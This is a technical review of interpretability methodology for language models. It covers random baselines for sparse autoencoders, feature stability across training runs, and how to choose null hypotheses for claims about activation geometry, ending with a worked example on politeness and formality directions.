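The decoder contains the directions $d_j$ and a constant vector $b$. The encoder computes the coefficients $z_j$ from $x$, most of which are zero. A direction and its coefficient form a latent. The encoder determines when a latent is active, and the decoder determines what the latent adds to the reconstruction. Training reduces the reconstruction error while keeping few latents active.

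Sparse autoencoders are based on the superposition hypothesis, the idea that a network represents more features than it has dimensions by giving each feature a direction and using only a few at a time. The geometric claim is that the learned directions are the network's features. Accurate reconstruction can't establish this because, as *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) explains, different sets of directions can account for the same activations. Researchers therefore use other scores as evidence, such as how well a short description predicts when a latent is active. Random baselines show how high those scores can be when part of the structure is random.

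### A test with known features

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) first used artificial activations whose true features they knew. They drew 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions and made each activation by summing 20 of them on average. They then trained four kinds of autoencoder, each with 3,200 latents, of which an average of 20 were active at a time, matching the true features.

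In the more realistic version, the most common features were about 20,000 times as frequent as the rarest. All four autoencoders explained about 71% of the variance, but three of them (BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka) recovered only 7–9% of the true features, and nearly all the features they recovered were common ones. TopK, which keeps a fixed number of coefficients for every activation, recovered 43%.

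The uneven frequencies explain part of this gap. The most common 9% of features account for about 59% of all feature activity, so an autoencoder can explain much of the variance without finding the rest. But the gap was even wider when all features were equally common. BatchTopK then explained about 67% of the variance, yet only three of the 3,200 features had a cosine above 0.8 with any learned direction. TopK recovered 99.9% of the features in the same setting.

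### Freezing part of the autoencoder

Nobody knows the true features of a language model, so Korznikov and colleagues compared fully trained autoencoders with three partly random ones:

- **Frozen decoder:** the directions stay at their random starting values, and only the encoder and the constant vector learn.
- **Softly frozen decoder:** each direction can move but must keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its random start. The encoder learns freely.
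- **Frozen encoder:** the encoder's vectors stay random, while the activation thresholds and the decoder learn.

They drew the random vectors from either an isotropic distribution or a Gaussian with the same covariance as real activations, and scaled them to length 1.

The main tests used 73,728 latents on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, whose activations have 2,304 coordinates. In the interpretability test, one language model described a latent from the texts that activated it most, and another used the description to predict which of 100 texts activated the latent. Half of the texts activated it, so guessing would score 0.5. Sparse probing measured how accurately a classifier could detect a concept, such as a text's language, from a single latent. Causal editing changed latents to alter one fact about a subject, such as the country Paris is in, while leaving other facts unchanged.

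The best baseline scores were close to those from full training, with 0.87 against 0.90 for interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 for probing and 0.73 against 0.72 for editing. No single baseline did this well on all three measures. The probing score comes from the frozen decoder and the editing score from the softly frozen decoder. The table gives results for BatchTopK with an average of 160 active latents.

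| Version | Explained variance | Probing | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Softly frozen decoder, cosine at least 0.80 | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Softly frozen decoder, cosine at least 0.90 | 0.734 | 0.639 | 0.712 |
| Softly frozen decoder, cosine at least 0.95 | 0.691 | 0.637 | 0.681 |
| Frozen decoder, isotropic | 0.430 | 0.669 | 0.562 |
| Frozen decoder, covariance-matched | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
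| Frozen encoder, isotropic | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |
| Frozen encoder, covariance-matched | 0.112 | 0.609 | 0.400 |

Matching the covariance helped the frozen decoder reconstruct activations but made no clear difference to its other scores. It made the frozen encoder worse on all three measures, perhaps because many latents then responded to the same few high-variance directions. In their main comparisons, Korznikov and colleagues used whichever version scored better for each baseline, which makes the baselines harder to beat.

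### How much the baselines can still learn

The softly frozen decoder is much less random than its name suggests, because each direction can move until its cosine with its random start falls to 0.8. At that limit, it can have a component of 0.6 in any perpendicular direction, since $0.8^2 + 0.6^2 = 1$. With 2,304 coordinates, 0.6 is about 29 times the standard deviation of the cosine between isotropic random vectors. Among 73,728 random starts, the closest to any given feature typically has a cosine of about 0.09 with it. Moving that start toward the feature as far as the limit allows raises the cosine to about 0.67.

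Korznikov and colleagues calculate a probability below $10^{-315}$ that any starting direction has a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with a given feature. This rules out exact alignment with an arbitrary feature, but not substantial partial alignment.

The editing score averages success at changing the target fact and success at preserving the others, so an edit with no effect would score about 0.5. Above that baseline, full training gains 0.22, the softly frozen decoder 0.23, and the frozen decoder at most 0.06. Even under the strictest soft limit, a cosine of 0.95, the gain is 0.18. Small learned movements of the decoder directions therefore seem to produce most of the editing success, and fixed random directions do not match full training.

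Interpretability and probing scores have a different weakness as tests of the decoder, which is that they depend on when latents are active. The encoder determines this, and it learns freely in both decoder baselines. The baselines' good scores therefore show that a latent can be easy to describe even if its decoder direction is far from any feature. The frozen encoder is the more relevant baseline for these scores, and it did worse. Only about 30% of its latents scored above 0.7 for interpretability, whereas the softly frozen decoder averaged 0.88.

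The statistical tests also don't support saying that most of the baselines "match" full training. Across two autoencoder types, three model layers and five baselines, full training was significantly better in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, 21 of the 30 for probing and 20 of the 30 for editing. With three random seeds per version, the remaining comparisons could easily have missed real differences. The editing test was uninformative at the other two layers, in Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B, where every version, including the fully trained ones, scored between 0.48 and 0.54.

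### Autoencoders on random networks

A random-weight network can test whether a score depends on anything the language model learned. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained autoencoders on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. Here the autoencoder learns normally, and the language model is random. They compared the trained models with four alternatives:

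- Gaussian weights with the mean and variance of each trained weight matrix, including the token embeddings.
- The same random weights, but with the trained embeddings and unembeddings.
- The original weights from before training.
- The trained model with a fresh Gaussian vector in place of each token's embedding every time the token occurs.

The last alternative is a control that should fail, because the same word no longer has a consistent vector.

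The main interpretability score measured how well a language model could judge, from a latent's description, whether marked tokens in a text activated that latent. In many settings, the random networks scored about as well as the trained ones, while the control scored near chance. Explained variance and the cosine between original and reconstructed activations were also similar for trained and random networks. The interpretability gap was wider for the smallest models. Earlier work had also found clear differences for one-layer transformers and models trained on chess.

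The scores are high partly because a random network still gives the same word similar vectors in different texts, and a latent that responds to a single word is easy to describe. In the random versions of Pythia-6.9B, for example, latents responded to "trainers", "papers" and "Stark" (in both "Starkville" and "Tony Stark").

Random weights can also preserve sparse structure in the input. If the input is $x = Dz$, where $z$ has few nonzero entries, then a random matrix $W$ turns it into $Wx = (WD)z$, which has the same coefficients but different directions. In simulations, small random networks with nonlinear layers even made their inputs easier to reconstruct sparsely. Heap and colleagues do not determine which effect matters more in a full transformer.

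They could separate the trained and random networks by measuring how a latent's activity is spread over different tokens. If a share $q_v$ of the activity falls on token $v$, the entropy is

$$H = -\sum_v q_v \log q_v.$$

A latent's entropy over tokens is zero if it responds to one token and $\log 8$ if it responds equally to eight. Entropy rose through the layers of the trained models but tended to stay low in the random ones. The control's uninterpretable latents also had high entropy, so high entropy alone isn't a sign of meaning. Only the trained network had latents that were active on many different tokens and still matched their descriptions well. The average interpretability score doesn't show this difference, because a latent for one word can score as well as a latent for an abstract idea.

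### Do the same features come back?

Another approach is to train several autoencoders from different random starts and check whether they find the same directions. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 autoencoders with 16,384 latents each on one layer of GPT-2. They counted a latent as reappearing if another autoencoder had a direction whose cosine similarity with it was at least 0.7. On average, a latent reappeared in about 75% of the other runs. About half reappeared in at least 95% of runs, and about a tenth in 5% or fewer.

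The share of stable latents fell sharply when the procedure was repeated on a GPT-2 with random weights. Interpretability scores could still be high for the random model, so stability revealed a difference that those scores did not. In the trained model, removing stable latents damaged reconstruction and next-token prediction much more than removing four times as many unstable ones.

Stability across runs is limited evidence for an individual feature, because autoencoders trained the same way on the same data can make the same mistake, such as merging two features that usually occur together. A direction that doesn't reappear is also not necessarily noise. The unstable latents of different runs spanned similar subspaces, so the runs may find the same subspace but divide it into different directions.

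Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, tested whether matching latents from different training runs have the same effect on a network. In two image models, Li removed a latent's contribution, recorded the change in the model's output, and did the same for its closest match from another run. A pair passed if the squared difference between the two changes was at most a quarter of the squared size of the first. Between 12% and 70% of pairs passed, depending on the model, layer and dictionary size. No pair passed when the second autoencoder had a frozen random decoder.

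The random decoder's pass rate of zero was almost inevitable. At the layer where the removal takes place, the smallest possible error for a pair is $1 - c^2\rho^2$, where $c$ is the cosine between the two directions and $\rho$ is the cosine between their activation patterns. A pair passes only if $c\rho$ is at least 0.87, but the best match among 6,144 isotropic random directions in 768 dimensions typically has a cosine of about 0.14. The error at the output can differ from the error at the layer, but applying the same threshold at the layer predicted the result for at least 98.7% of matched pairs. The substantial pass rate for trained pairs is therefore more informative than its margin over the random decoder.

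Li's autoencoders also illustrate that reconstruction alone establishes little. For one layer of the image model SigLIP, autoencoders trained on real activations left 9.6% of the variance unexplained, while those trained on Gaussian vectors with the same covariance left 10.6%.

Learned latents can also outperform random ones on practical tasks. *Sparse Autoencoders Are a Shared Coordinate System for Symbolic Matching* (2026) replaced an autoencoder's encoder with a random one of the same size and used the latents to match corresponding items. On three biomedical tasks, the learned latents scored 0.10 to 0.13 higher in mean reciprocal rank, which is the average of 1 divided by the position of the correct match. Both versions had nearly the same average number of active latents, but 11% of the random version's latents were never active in the sample used to set the threshold. Some of its disadvantage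 may therefore come from using the dictionary unevenly.

Even a causal comparison with a random dictionary can reverse depending on how the effect is scaled. Noël (2026), in *Where You Measure Decides What You Measure*, switched off rarely active latents and measured how much the next-token probabilities changed. The effect was 0.68 times that of equally rare latents from a random dictionary. When each effect was divided by the size of the vector removed, the ratio was 1.69. Both differences were significant, so readers need to know the scaling to interpret either ratio.

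### Weak scores or unreal features?

The random baselines could support the conclusion that common scores are too weak to establish that an autoencoder has found a network's features, or the stronger conclusion that the learned directions are not the network's features. The abstract of an early version of *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, by Korznikov and colleagues, leaned towards the stronger conclusion, stating that current autoencoders "do not reliably decompose models' internal mechanisms". The later version concludes only that the metrics are insufficient, and Heap and colleagues likewise say that their results do not imply that autoencoders fail to learn meaningful features.

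The evidence supports the first conclusion, most clearly for reconstruction and average interpretability scores, but doesn't establish the second. If a score is equally high for learned and random directions, we can't use it to tell whether the learned ones are better. For the same reason, the competitive scores of TopK's frozen versions on Gemma don't show that TopK failed to find true features there. Korznikov and colleagues took those scores as a sign that TopK's success with artificial features does not carry over to real activations.

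The best evidence for the second conclusion is the artificial test, because its true features are known, but that test may be harder than the real problem. In sparse recovery theory, the number of dimensions needed to recover $k$ active features out of $m$ is some constant times $k \log(m/k)$. In the artificial test, $k \log(m/k)$ is 102 and there are 100 dimensions. In Gemma, which has 2,304 dimensions, $k \log(m/k)$ would be about 980 if there were as many features as the autoencoder has latents and 160 were active at once. Heap and colleagues used an easier problem, with 512 features in 256 dimensions and about five active at once, and their autoencoders recovered the features almost perfectly when the sparsity penalty was right. Nobody knows how many features a real model has, so neither simulation gives a recovery rate for language models.

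The results on stability, token entropy and matching tasks show that autoencoders pick up structure that random networks or random dictionaries lack, which is evidence against dismissing all learned latents as artefacts. They don't show that every latent is a separate feature of the network. The share of directions that have a match in a second run also depends on the size of the dictionary. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026), it fell from 91.8% with 512 latents to 54.5% with 32,768.

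## When does a stricter null give the wrong answer?

A null that preserves more of the data's structure usually gives fewer false positives, but it can also hide a real pattern. The covariance-matched null, which draws Gaussian vectors with the same mean and covariance as the real data, hides a real pattern when a few extreme values dominate the covariance or when the covariance already contains the pattern under test. If the sample is small, this null can lead to either false positives or missed patterns.

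### Massive activations and saturated nulls

Reblitz-Richardson drew pairs of directions from this null for three language models and measured the cosines between them. The 95th percentile was 0.26 for OLMo-3, 0.90 for Llama-3.1-8B and 0.995 for Qwen2.5-7B. Using the 95th percentile as the threshold leaves almost no room for a real effect in Qwen. The real directions were distorted too. Qwen's directions for ethics and morality look nearly identical, with a cosine of 0.90, but that is below the null's threshold.

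The cause is massive activations, values several orders of magnitude larger than typical ones. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (2024) found them in a few fixed coordinates and at only a few tokens. In LLaMA2-7B, for example, they occur in two coordinates, at the first token and at the first full stop or line break.

A few such tokens are enough to dominate the covariance. Suppose one token in 100 has a value of 3,000 in one coordinate, while all other values in a 4,096-dimensional space have a standard deviation of 1. That coordinate then accounts for 96% of the variance. In about five out of six Gaussian surrogates, its square is larger than the sum of the squares of all the other coordinates. Most surrogates therefore lie close to a single line, although 99% of the real vectors have an ordinary value in that coordinate.

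In Qwen2.5-7B, one coordinate held 59% of the variance, which on its own would allow a participation ratio of up to 2.9. The measured ratio was 1.0, so a single axis must hold at least 95% of the variance. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) offers a likely explanation: the affected coordinates spike together in almost fixed ratios, so they form one axis. These spikes appear around the fourth of the model's 28 layers and disappear in the last two, so most of the layers that researchers study contain them.

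Newer designs have the same problem. Su, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models*, found massive activations in 12 public models that combine full attention with alternatives that need less computation. The values peak just before each full-attention layer. In smaller test models with one full-attention layer in twelve, the values between peaks averaged only 5–47% of the peak height, so the risk of saturation depends on the layer.

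The main remedy is to standardize each coordinate:

$$z_i = \frac{x_i - \mu_i}{\sigma_i},$$

where $\mu_i$ and $\sigma_i$ are the coordinate's mean and standard deviation. Reblitz-Richardson estimates them from activations at the same position and in the same format, leaving out the tokens with massive activations, and then recomputes both the concept directions and the null. Unlike whitening, standardizing keeps the correlations. Five coordinates that always spike together still form an axis with a variance of 5, but the total variance is now in the thousands.

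Standardizing raised Qwen's participation ratio from 1.0 to 39, which by the $1/\sqrt{P}$ formula cuts the standard deviation of a chance cosine from about 1 to 0.16. OLMo-3 had no dominant coordinate. Its ratio rose from 43 to 94, and the conclusions about it did not change. Timkey and van Schijndel had found that standardizing also brought cosines between words closer to human similarity ratings in almost every layer of four older models. Subtracting the mean alone had little effect in the last layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, because it left the large variances in place.

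However, standardizing removes real differences in variance along with the distorting ones. Reblitz-Richardson's alternative is to delete the dominant coordinates, but the two methods disagreed in one test of how much of a direction for refusing requests lay in a subspace for moral content. After standardizing, the refusal direction scored 0.20, above the control directions' 0.10. After deletion, it scored 0.21, below the controls' 0.45 to 0.55. Reblitz-Richardson concludes that such a disagreement calls for a different position or prompt format, since no adjustment to the null can settle it.

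Neither remedy implies that the model ignores these coordinates. When Su and colleagues deleted the four largest values before every full-attention layer, average benchmark accuracy fell by 22–64%.

### A known effect that scores below the null

A null can also be too demanding when no coordinate dominates. Reblitz-Richardson built the moral subspace from three directions, each the difference between two average activations, and scored any other direction by the length of its projection onto that subspace. The score ranges from 0 for a perpendicular direction to 1 for a direction inside the subspace. As a positive control, Reblitz-Richardson left out moral directions one at a time and projected each onto the span of the others.

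At the control token just before OLMo-3's reply, the positive controls scored between 0.40 and 0.47, below the null's 95th percentile of 0.557. A direction known to concern morality would therefore have failed the test, so a score of 0.45 for the refusal direction would not have shown that refusal is unrelated to morality.

The activations at this token have a participation ratio of only 14.7. In an isotropic space with $P$ dimensions, a random direction has on average $3/P$ of its squared length in a given three-dimensional subspace, so its typical score is

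$$\sqrt{3/14.7} = 0.45.$$

The positive controls scored about the same as a typical random direction. If 4,096 dimensions were used equally, a random direction would typically score 0.03, and a score of 0.45 would be overwhelming evidence. Standardizing lowered the null's threshold only to 0.52, because the largest coordinate holds just 0.2% of the variance.

A low participation ratio is a warning sign, but the positive control is the test of whether the method can detect a real effect at that position. Another model, GPT-OSS-20B, had a participation ratio of about 9 at its control token, but its positive control still scored 0.53, above the null of 0.48. If the control fails, the researcher can move to a position with more variation. For example, OLMo-3's participation ratio at the end of the user's request was 62.8, which lowers the typical random score to 0.22.

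Reblitz-Richardson also suggests comparing two directions at the narrow position by their cosine. In OLMo-3, the directions for refusing and for making a moral judgment had a cosine of about 0.10 there, compared with a null threshold of 0.41. This low cosine counts against a strong overlap, but it doesn't establish the active separation that Reblitz-Richardson infers from it. With so few effective dimensions, two unrelated directions would have a cosine this close to zero roughly a third of the time.

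### Too few vectors to estimate a covariance

With $n$ vectors, the sample covariance has at most $n-1$ nonzero eigenvalues. *Eigenvectors of some large sample covariance matrix ensembles* (2009) explains that the largest sample eigenvalues are systematically too large and the smallest too small. If the true variance is 1 in each of 4,096 directions and there are 1,024 vectors, about 3,000 sample eigenvalues are zero and the rest range from 1 to 9.

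Surrogates from this covariance are too concentrated. Their estimated dimension is too low and their neighbourhoods overlap too much, which raises their Ollivier–Ricci curvature. The null therefore makes low dimension or high curvature in real data harder to detect, and it can make ordinary data look unusually high-dimensional. Quigley gives these biases the opposite signs in one passage, which contradicts both the mechanism he describes there and his later discussion.

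Ledoit–Wolf shrinkage mixes the sample covariance with an isotropic one, which gives every direction some variance. *Covariance Estimation* (2012) describes the trade-off between the sample covariance, which is unbiased but unstable, and an isotropic matrix, which is stable but can be badly biased if the true covariance has a different structure. When the data are anisotropic, the mixture makes the surrogates too isotropic.

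| Covariance used for the null | Surrogates | Claim of low dimension | Claim of high curvature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sample covariance, few vectors | Too concentrated | Hidden | Hidden |
| Ledoit–Wolf shrinkage | Too round | Exaggerated | Exaggerated |

Quigley measured the second bias on Gaussian vectors that had unequal variances but no other structure. With 50 to 200 vectors in 300 dimensions, the shrunken null gave a standardized excess of +2.4 to +5.1 for curvature and −2.9 to −4.6 for dimension. Many of these would pass his usual threshold of 3. In the same test on the centres of 50 word clusters from GloVe, the curvature excess was +3.8, which shrinkage alone could explain. The dimension excess was −12, well beyond the range for the Gaussian vectors.

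A researcher with few vectors can run this kind of calibration on structureless data with similar eigenvalues. For small clusters of words, Quigley preferred another option, comparing each cluster with random subsets of the same size drawn from the real vectors. This avoids estimating a covariance, but it tests whether the cluster differs from the rest of the vocabulary rather than from a Gaussian.

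Comparing the participation ratios of the data and the surrogates can reveal a poor fit, but estimates of the participation ratio are themselves biased. *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples* shows that recording only some of a brain's neurons lowers the estimate, just as using few stimuli does. With 100 neurons and 200 stimuli, a true value of 50 would be estimated at about 29. The paper corrects this bias by averaging only over products of different stimuli and different neurons.

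Noise has the opposite effect. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) considers vectors that are averages over several contexts and therefore contain some estimation noise. If the true vectors vary equally along ten axes of a 1,000-dimensional space, adding noise in every direction with 1% of the variance along each of those axes raises the participation ratio from 10 to 39. The paper's remedy is to average each half of the contexts separately and use the covariance between the two sets of averages, because their noise is independent.

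### Clusters inside the covariance

Even a perfectly estimated covariance can hide an effect. Suppose half of 1,000 vectors in 100 dimensions express a concept. The vectors with and without the concept form two clusters, centred at +3 and −3 on the first axis, each with a variance of 1 in every direction. The distance between the clusters raises the variance on that axis from 1 to $1 + 3^2 = 10$, so the concept creates the leading eigenvector.

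The covariance-matched null has the same leading eigenvector as the data. Its surrogates are Gaussian, so they form one long cloud instead of two clusters, but they have the same variance along the concept's direction. Apart from sampling error, the statistics compare as follows.

| Statistic | Two clusters | Covariance-matched null |
|---|---|---|
| Share of variance on the leading axis | 9.2% | 9.2% |
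| Participation ratio | 60 | 60 |
| Cluster index | 0.917 | 0.942 |
| Kurtosis along the leading axis | 1.38 | 3 |
| Vectors within 1 unit of the centre on that axis | 2% | 25% |

The first two statistics depend only on the covariance, so they can't detect the clusters no matter how much data there is. This null also can't show that the leading axis matches the concept, because the surrogates' leading axis matches it too.

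The same problem affects comparisons with other directions. Suppose a second concept has a cosine of 0.4 with the first. If the clusters' separation didn't contribute to the covariance, random directions would typically have cosines of about 0.1 with the first axis, and 0.4 would be four standard deviations from zero. Under the matched null, the typical cosine is 0.3, so 0.4 is unremarkable. If the labels are known, the researcher can remove the separation from the null by subtracting each group's mean before computing the covariance. The subtraction removes a little variance even if the groups are meaningless, so a run with shuffled labels is a useful check.

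The other three statistics depend on the shape of the distribution. The cluster index comes from splitting the vectors into two groups that are as compact as possible, and dividing the squared distances to the group means by the squared distances to the overall mean. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Significance of Clustering using Soft Thresholding*, show that for a Gaussian it equals

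$$1 - \frac{2}{\pi}\cdot\frac{\lambda_1}{\sum_i \lambda_i}.$$

A small sample inflates the estimate of $\lambda_1$, which, by the formula, makes the test too strict. A correction that shrinks the estimate too far makes the test too lenient.

With 1,000 vectors, the gap between 0.917 and 0.942 is about nine standard deviations. But the cluster index works here only because the clusters lie along the widest axis. If another axis, unrelated to the clusters, has a larger variance, the best split into two groups may cut across that axis and miss the clusters. Chakravarti, Balakrishnan and Wasserman (2019) studied this case in *Gaussian Mixture Clustering Using Relative Tests of Fit*. For the clusters in this example, their theorem guarantees detection with enough data if the other axis has a variance below 10, and rules out such a guarantee if the variance is above 83. A coordinate with massive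 activations could easily have a variance above 83.

Kurtosis, the average fourth power of the deviations divided by the squared variance, can reveal clusters on a narrower axis if the researcher examines each axis separately. Two equal clusters lower the kurtosis on an axis by $2r^2$, where $r$ is the share of that axis's variance due to the separation between the clusters. Here $r$ is 0.9, so the kurtosis drops by 1.62, which is more than ten standard deviations with 1,000 vectors. A version of kurtosis that combines all 100 axes also drops by 1.62, but this is only 0.2 standard deviations because the other 99 axes add noise.

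Kurtosis can also miss clusters. If about 21% of the vectors belong to one cluster and 79% to the other, the kurtosis equals that of a Gaussian, though the distribution is visibly lopsided. *Powerful Significance Testing for Unbalanced Clusters* (2023) shows that the cluster index also works less well when clusters differ in size.

Chakravarti and colleagues propose a more general test. They fit one Gaussian and a mixture of two Gaussians to half of the data, and check which gives the other half a higher likelihood. With enough data, this detects any fixed mixture of two Gaussians. But their theory assumes many more vectors than dimensions, so the test can't be applied directly to activations with thousands of coordinates.

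If the researcher knows which vectors express the concept, a label shuffle is much simpler. The two group means are 6 apart, and shuffled labels give differences with a standard deviation of 0.2 along the same axis, so the observed difference is 30 standard deviations above chance. This is consistent with the matched null's results for the covariance statistics, because the label shuffle tests whether the vectors differ by concept, while the matched null tests for structure beyond the covariance.

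### What a negative result can rule out

Failing to beat a strict null is evidence that a structure is absent only if the test would probably have detected it had it been present. That probability, the test's power, depends on the size of the effect, so Reblitz-Richardson recommends reporting the minimum detectable effect with every negative result. A researcher can find this minimum by planting effects of known size in surrogate data, running the complete test on each dataset and counting how often it detects the effect.

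For two equal clusters on a known axis, the calculation is short. The sample kurtosis of $n$ Gaussian values has a standard deviation of about $\sqrt{24/n}$. To detect the drop of $2r^2$ with 80% power at the 5% level, the researcher needs roughly

$$n = \frac{47}{r^4}.$$

For $r = 0.9$, that is about 70 vectors; for $r = 0.5$, about 750; and for $r = 0.2$, where the centres are one standard deviation apart, nearly 30,000. A study with 1,000 vectors that finds normal kurtosis can therefore rule out well-separated equal clusters but not heavily overlapping ones.

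More data don't always help. The participation ratio cannot distinguish the two clusters from their matched null with any amount of data, and more texts wouldn't make OLMo-3's control token less narrow.

Quigley's negative result on tree-likeness is some evidence against a strong hierarchy in GloVe, but his test could easily have missed a moderate one. On the sphere, GloVe's ratio of hyperbolicity to diameter was only slightly below the null average of 0.107, and the null's standard deviation was about 0.009. To pass his stricter threshold of about seven standard deviations, the ratio would have had to fall below 0.047, less than half the null average.

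## How should a researcher choose a null for a particular claim?

A suitable null reproduces every ordinary explanation of a result and leaves out only the effect that the researcher claims. The choice therefore starts from the claim and not from a list of methods. A researcher can proceed in seven steps:

1. Write the claim as a sentence that could be false. If no result could contradict it, no null can test it.
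2. List the simpler facts that could produce the same number, such as unequal variance or repeated templates. Each is a rival explanation.
3. Choose nulls that keep these facts and destroy only the claimed pattern. If a null also destroys a rival explanation, that rival may be the reason for a rejection.
4. Repeat every selection step in each surrogate, because the best of many attempts tends to be high even by chance.
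5. Run the whole test on simulated data that contain the simpler facts but not the effect. If clearly more than 5% of the runs are significant at the 5% level, the null is missing something.
6. Run the test on a positive control. A test that misses a known effect can't show that an unknown one is absent.
7. Report the raw effect, the mean and spread of the null distribution, and the result under each null. Readers can then see which rival explanations remain.

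### A cosine between politeness and formality

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a language model represents politeness and formality in similar ways. The researcher writes 20 templates (all numbers in this example are illustrative), such as "Would you kindly forward the ___?", which is polite and formal, and "Hey, grab me the ___", which is blunt and casual. The researcher then fills in the blank in each template to make 50 prompts for politeness and another 50 for formality.

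The politeness direction is the mean activation for polite prompts minus the mean for blunt ones. The formality direction is the mean for formal prompts minus the mean for casual ones. The activations have 4,096 coordinates, and the cosine between the two directions is 0.3.

"Politeness and formality share a geometry" is too vague to test. A testable version is that the politeness and formality directions have a higher cosine similarity than the same procedure would produce if the activations had nothing to do with either quality. This claim is only about angles, so confirming it wouldn't show that the model uses one mechanism for both. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* lists this kind of mismatch between what researchers measure and what they claim among the field's main failures. Its example is researchers reporting a classifier's ability to read a concept from activations as evidence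 that the network computes the concept.

At least two simpler facts could produce a cosine of 0.3. Activations vary more along some axes than others, so unrelated directions can have large cosines. The two directions also come from the same templates. Six of the ten polite templates are also among the ten formal ones, which means many templates push both directions the same way.

Under the **isotropic null**, the cosine has a standard deviation of 0.016, so the observed 0.3 is 19 standard deviations above zero. The researcher can claim only that these are not two random directions in a space with equal variance in every direction. Real activations don't have equal variance in every direction, so this result is not evidence about politeness or formality.

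**Covariance-matched null.** The researcher now draws pairs of Gaussian vectors with the same covariance as the real activations, whose participation ratio is 60. Their cosines have a standard deviation of 0.13, so the observed 0.3 is 2.3 standard deviations above zero, with a one-sided p-value of 0.01. The researcher may claim that the alignment is unusual for two unrelated directions drawn with this covariance. But the null doesn't include templates, so template reuse could still explain the result.

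**Template-restricted null.** Let $m_t$ be the mean activation for template $t$ minus the overall mean. Let $a_t$ be 1 for a polite template and −1 for a blunt one, and let $b_t$ be 1 for a formal template and −1 for a casual one. The directions are then proportional to $\sum_t a_t m_t$ and $\sum_t b_t m_t$. If the labels are meaningless and the templates are unrelated to one another, the dot products between different templates average zero. Only the products of a template with itself remain, so

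$$E[\cos] \approx \frac{\sum_t a_t b_t}{20} = \frac{12 - 8}{20} = 0.2.$$

The 12 is the number of templates whose labels match (six polite and formal, six blunt and casual), and the 8 is the number of remaining templates. Reused templates would therefore produce two thirds of the observed cosine on average, even if the model represented neither politeness nor formality.

More prompts per template wouldn't help. *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (2025) shows that the variance of a difference-of-means direction falls as $1/N$ when one of its two groups consists of $N$ independent random examples. But extra prompts from the same 20 templates only make the estimate of each template's mean more precise, and the 0.2 comes from those means. Writing five templates for each combination of labels would bring the expected value to zero.

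To build the null, the researcher keeps each template's two labels together and shuffles these pairs among the templates. This preserves the prompts, the templates and the overlap between the labels, and allows about eight billion arrangements. If the template means also have a participation ratio of 60, the surrogate cosines have a mean of 0.2 and a standard deviation of 0.12. The p-value for a cosine of 0.3 is then 0.21. The researcher can claim only that these data show no clear alignment beyond what the reused templates would produce.

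| Null | Mean cosine | Standard deviation | One-sided p-value for 0.3 | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isotropic | 0 | 0.016 | Practically zero | About 90% |
| Covariance-matched | 0 | 0.13 | 0.01 | About 45% |
| Template-restricted | 0.2 | 0.12 | 0.21 | 5% |

The last column comes from step 5. The simulated data contain differences between templates but no effect of politeness or formality, and each test uses a 5% threshold. Tests against the covariance-matched null, which looked strict, would find an alignment in nearly half of such datasets.

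The researcher may also have looked at every layer and reported the one with the highest cosine. If that search amounts to five independent attempts, the p-value under the covariance-matched null rises from 0.01 to about 0.05. To account for this, the researcher needs to run the same search on each surrogate, as in comparisons between models.

The negative result against the template null is weak too, because it can rule out a strong alignment but not a moderate one. A cosine must exceed about 0.40 to be significant, and planting alignments of known size would show that the true cosine needs to be at least about 0.49 for the test to detect it 80% of the time.

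A better experiment would include a version of every template for each of the four combinations of labels. The differences between templates would then cancel in both directions, and the researcher could shuffle labels within each template. If the cosine still stood out from the shuffled results, the researcher could claim that politer and more formal wording shift the activations in partly the same direction. Words that are both polite and formal, such as "kindly", could still explain the result, but using separate word lists for the two qualities would address this.

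### Nulls for other claims

The same steps lead to different nulls for different claims.

| Claim | Suitable null | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Two concept directions are aligned | Shuffle labels within or between templates, keep the overlap between the two sets of labels, and recompute both directions | Whether shared words or prompt length cause the alignment |
| Two subspaces overlap | Draw subspaces of the same rank from the real covariance, or keep each item's magnitude and randomize its direction | Which axes cause the overlap |
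| Labelled groups are separate | Shuffle labels only among items that match in template, frequency and length | Whether an unmatched property separates the groups |
| Categories form a simplex | Reassign real words at random among categories with the same parent, and score only words not used to locate the corners | Whether the arrangement reflects meaning or word counts |
| Items form a circle | Generate points with the same covariance but no ring, and compare the closing gap with that of an arch | Whether the model computes with the circle |
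| Dimension is low or curvature is high | Draw equally many Gaussian vectors with the same covariance | Whether clusters, hubs or a curved surface cause the excess |
| Two models are similar | Shuffle the pairing of items within broad categories, and repeat any search over layers | Whether similar inputs alone cause the similarity |
| Training created the structure | Randomize the weights whose contribution is in question, or retrain on shuffled text | Which part of training mattered, and whether the model uses the structure |

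A null must also be able to change the test statistic. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends random rotations of the activations as one of several nulls that take little compute. Rotations can test whether a pattern depends on individual coordinates. But they leave all angles and distances unchanged, so they can't test for an alignment, a circle or a low dimension.

Claims about training need particular care because a language model's token embeddings are trained as well as its layers. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* used linear regression to predict the latitude and longitude of places from the activations of Pythia-160m. The token embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variance. With these embeddings kept and all the later layers randomized, activations at the last layer still explained about 38%. The trained network's final layers beat this baseline by about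 25 standard deviations. The embeddings therefore contain much of the information about location, and the later layers add to it. Comparing the trained model with random guessing, or with a fully random network, would not have separated the two contributions.

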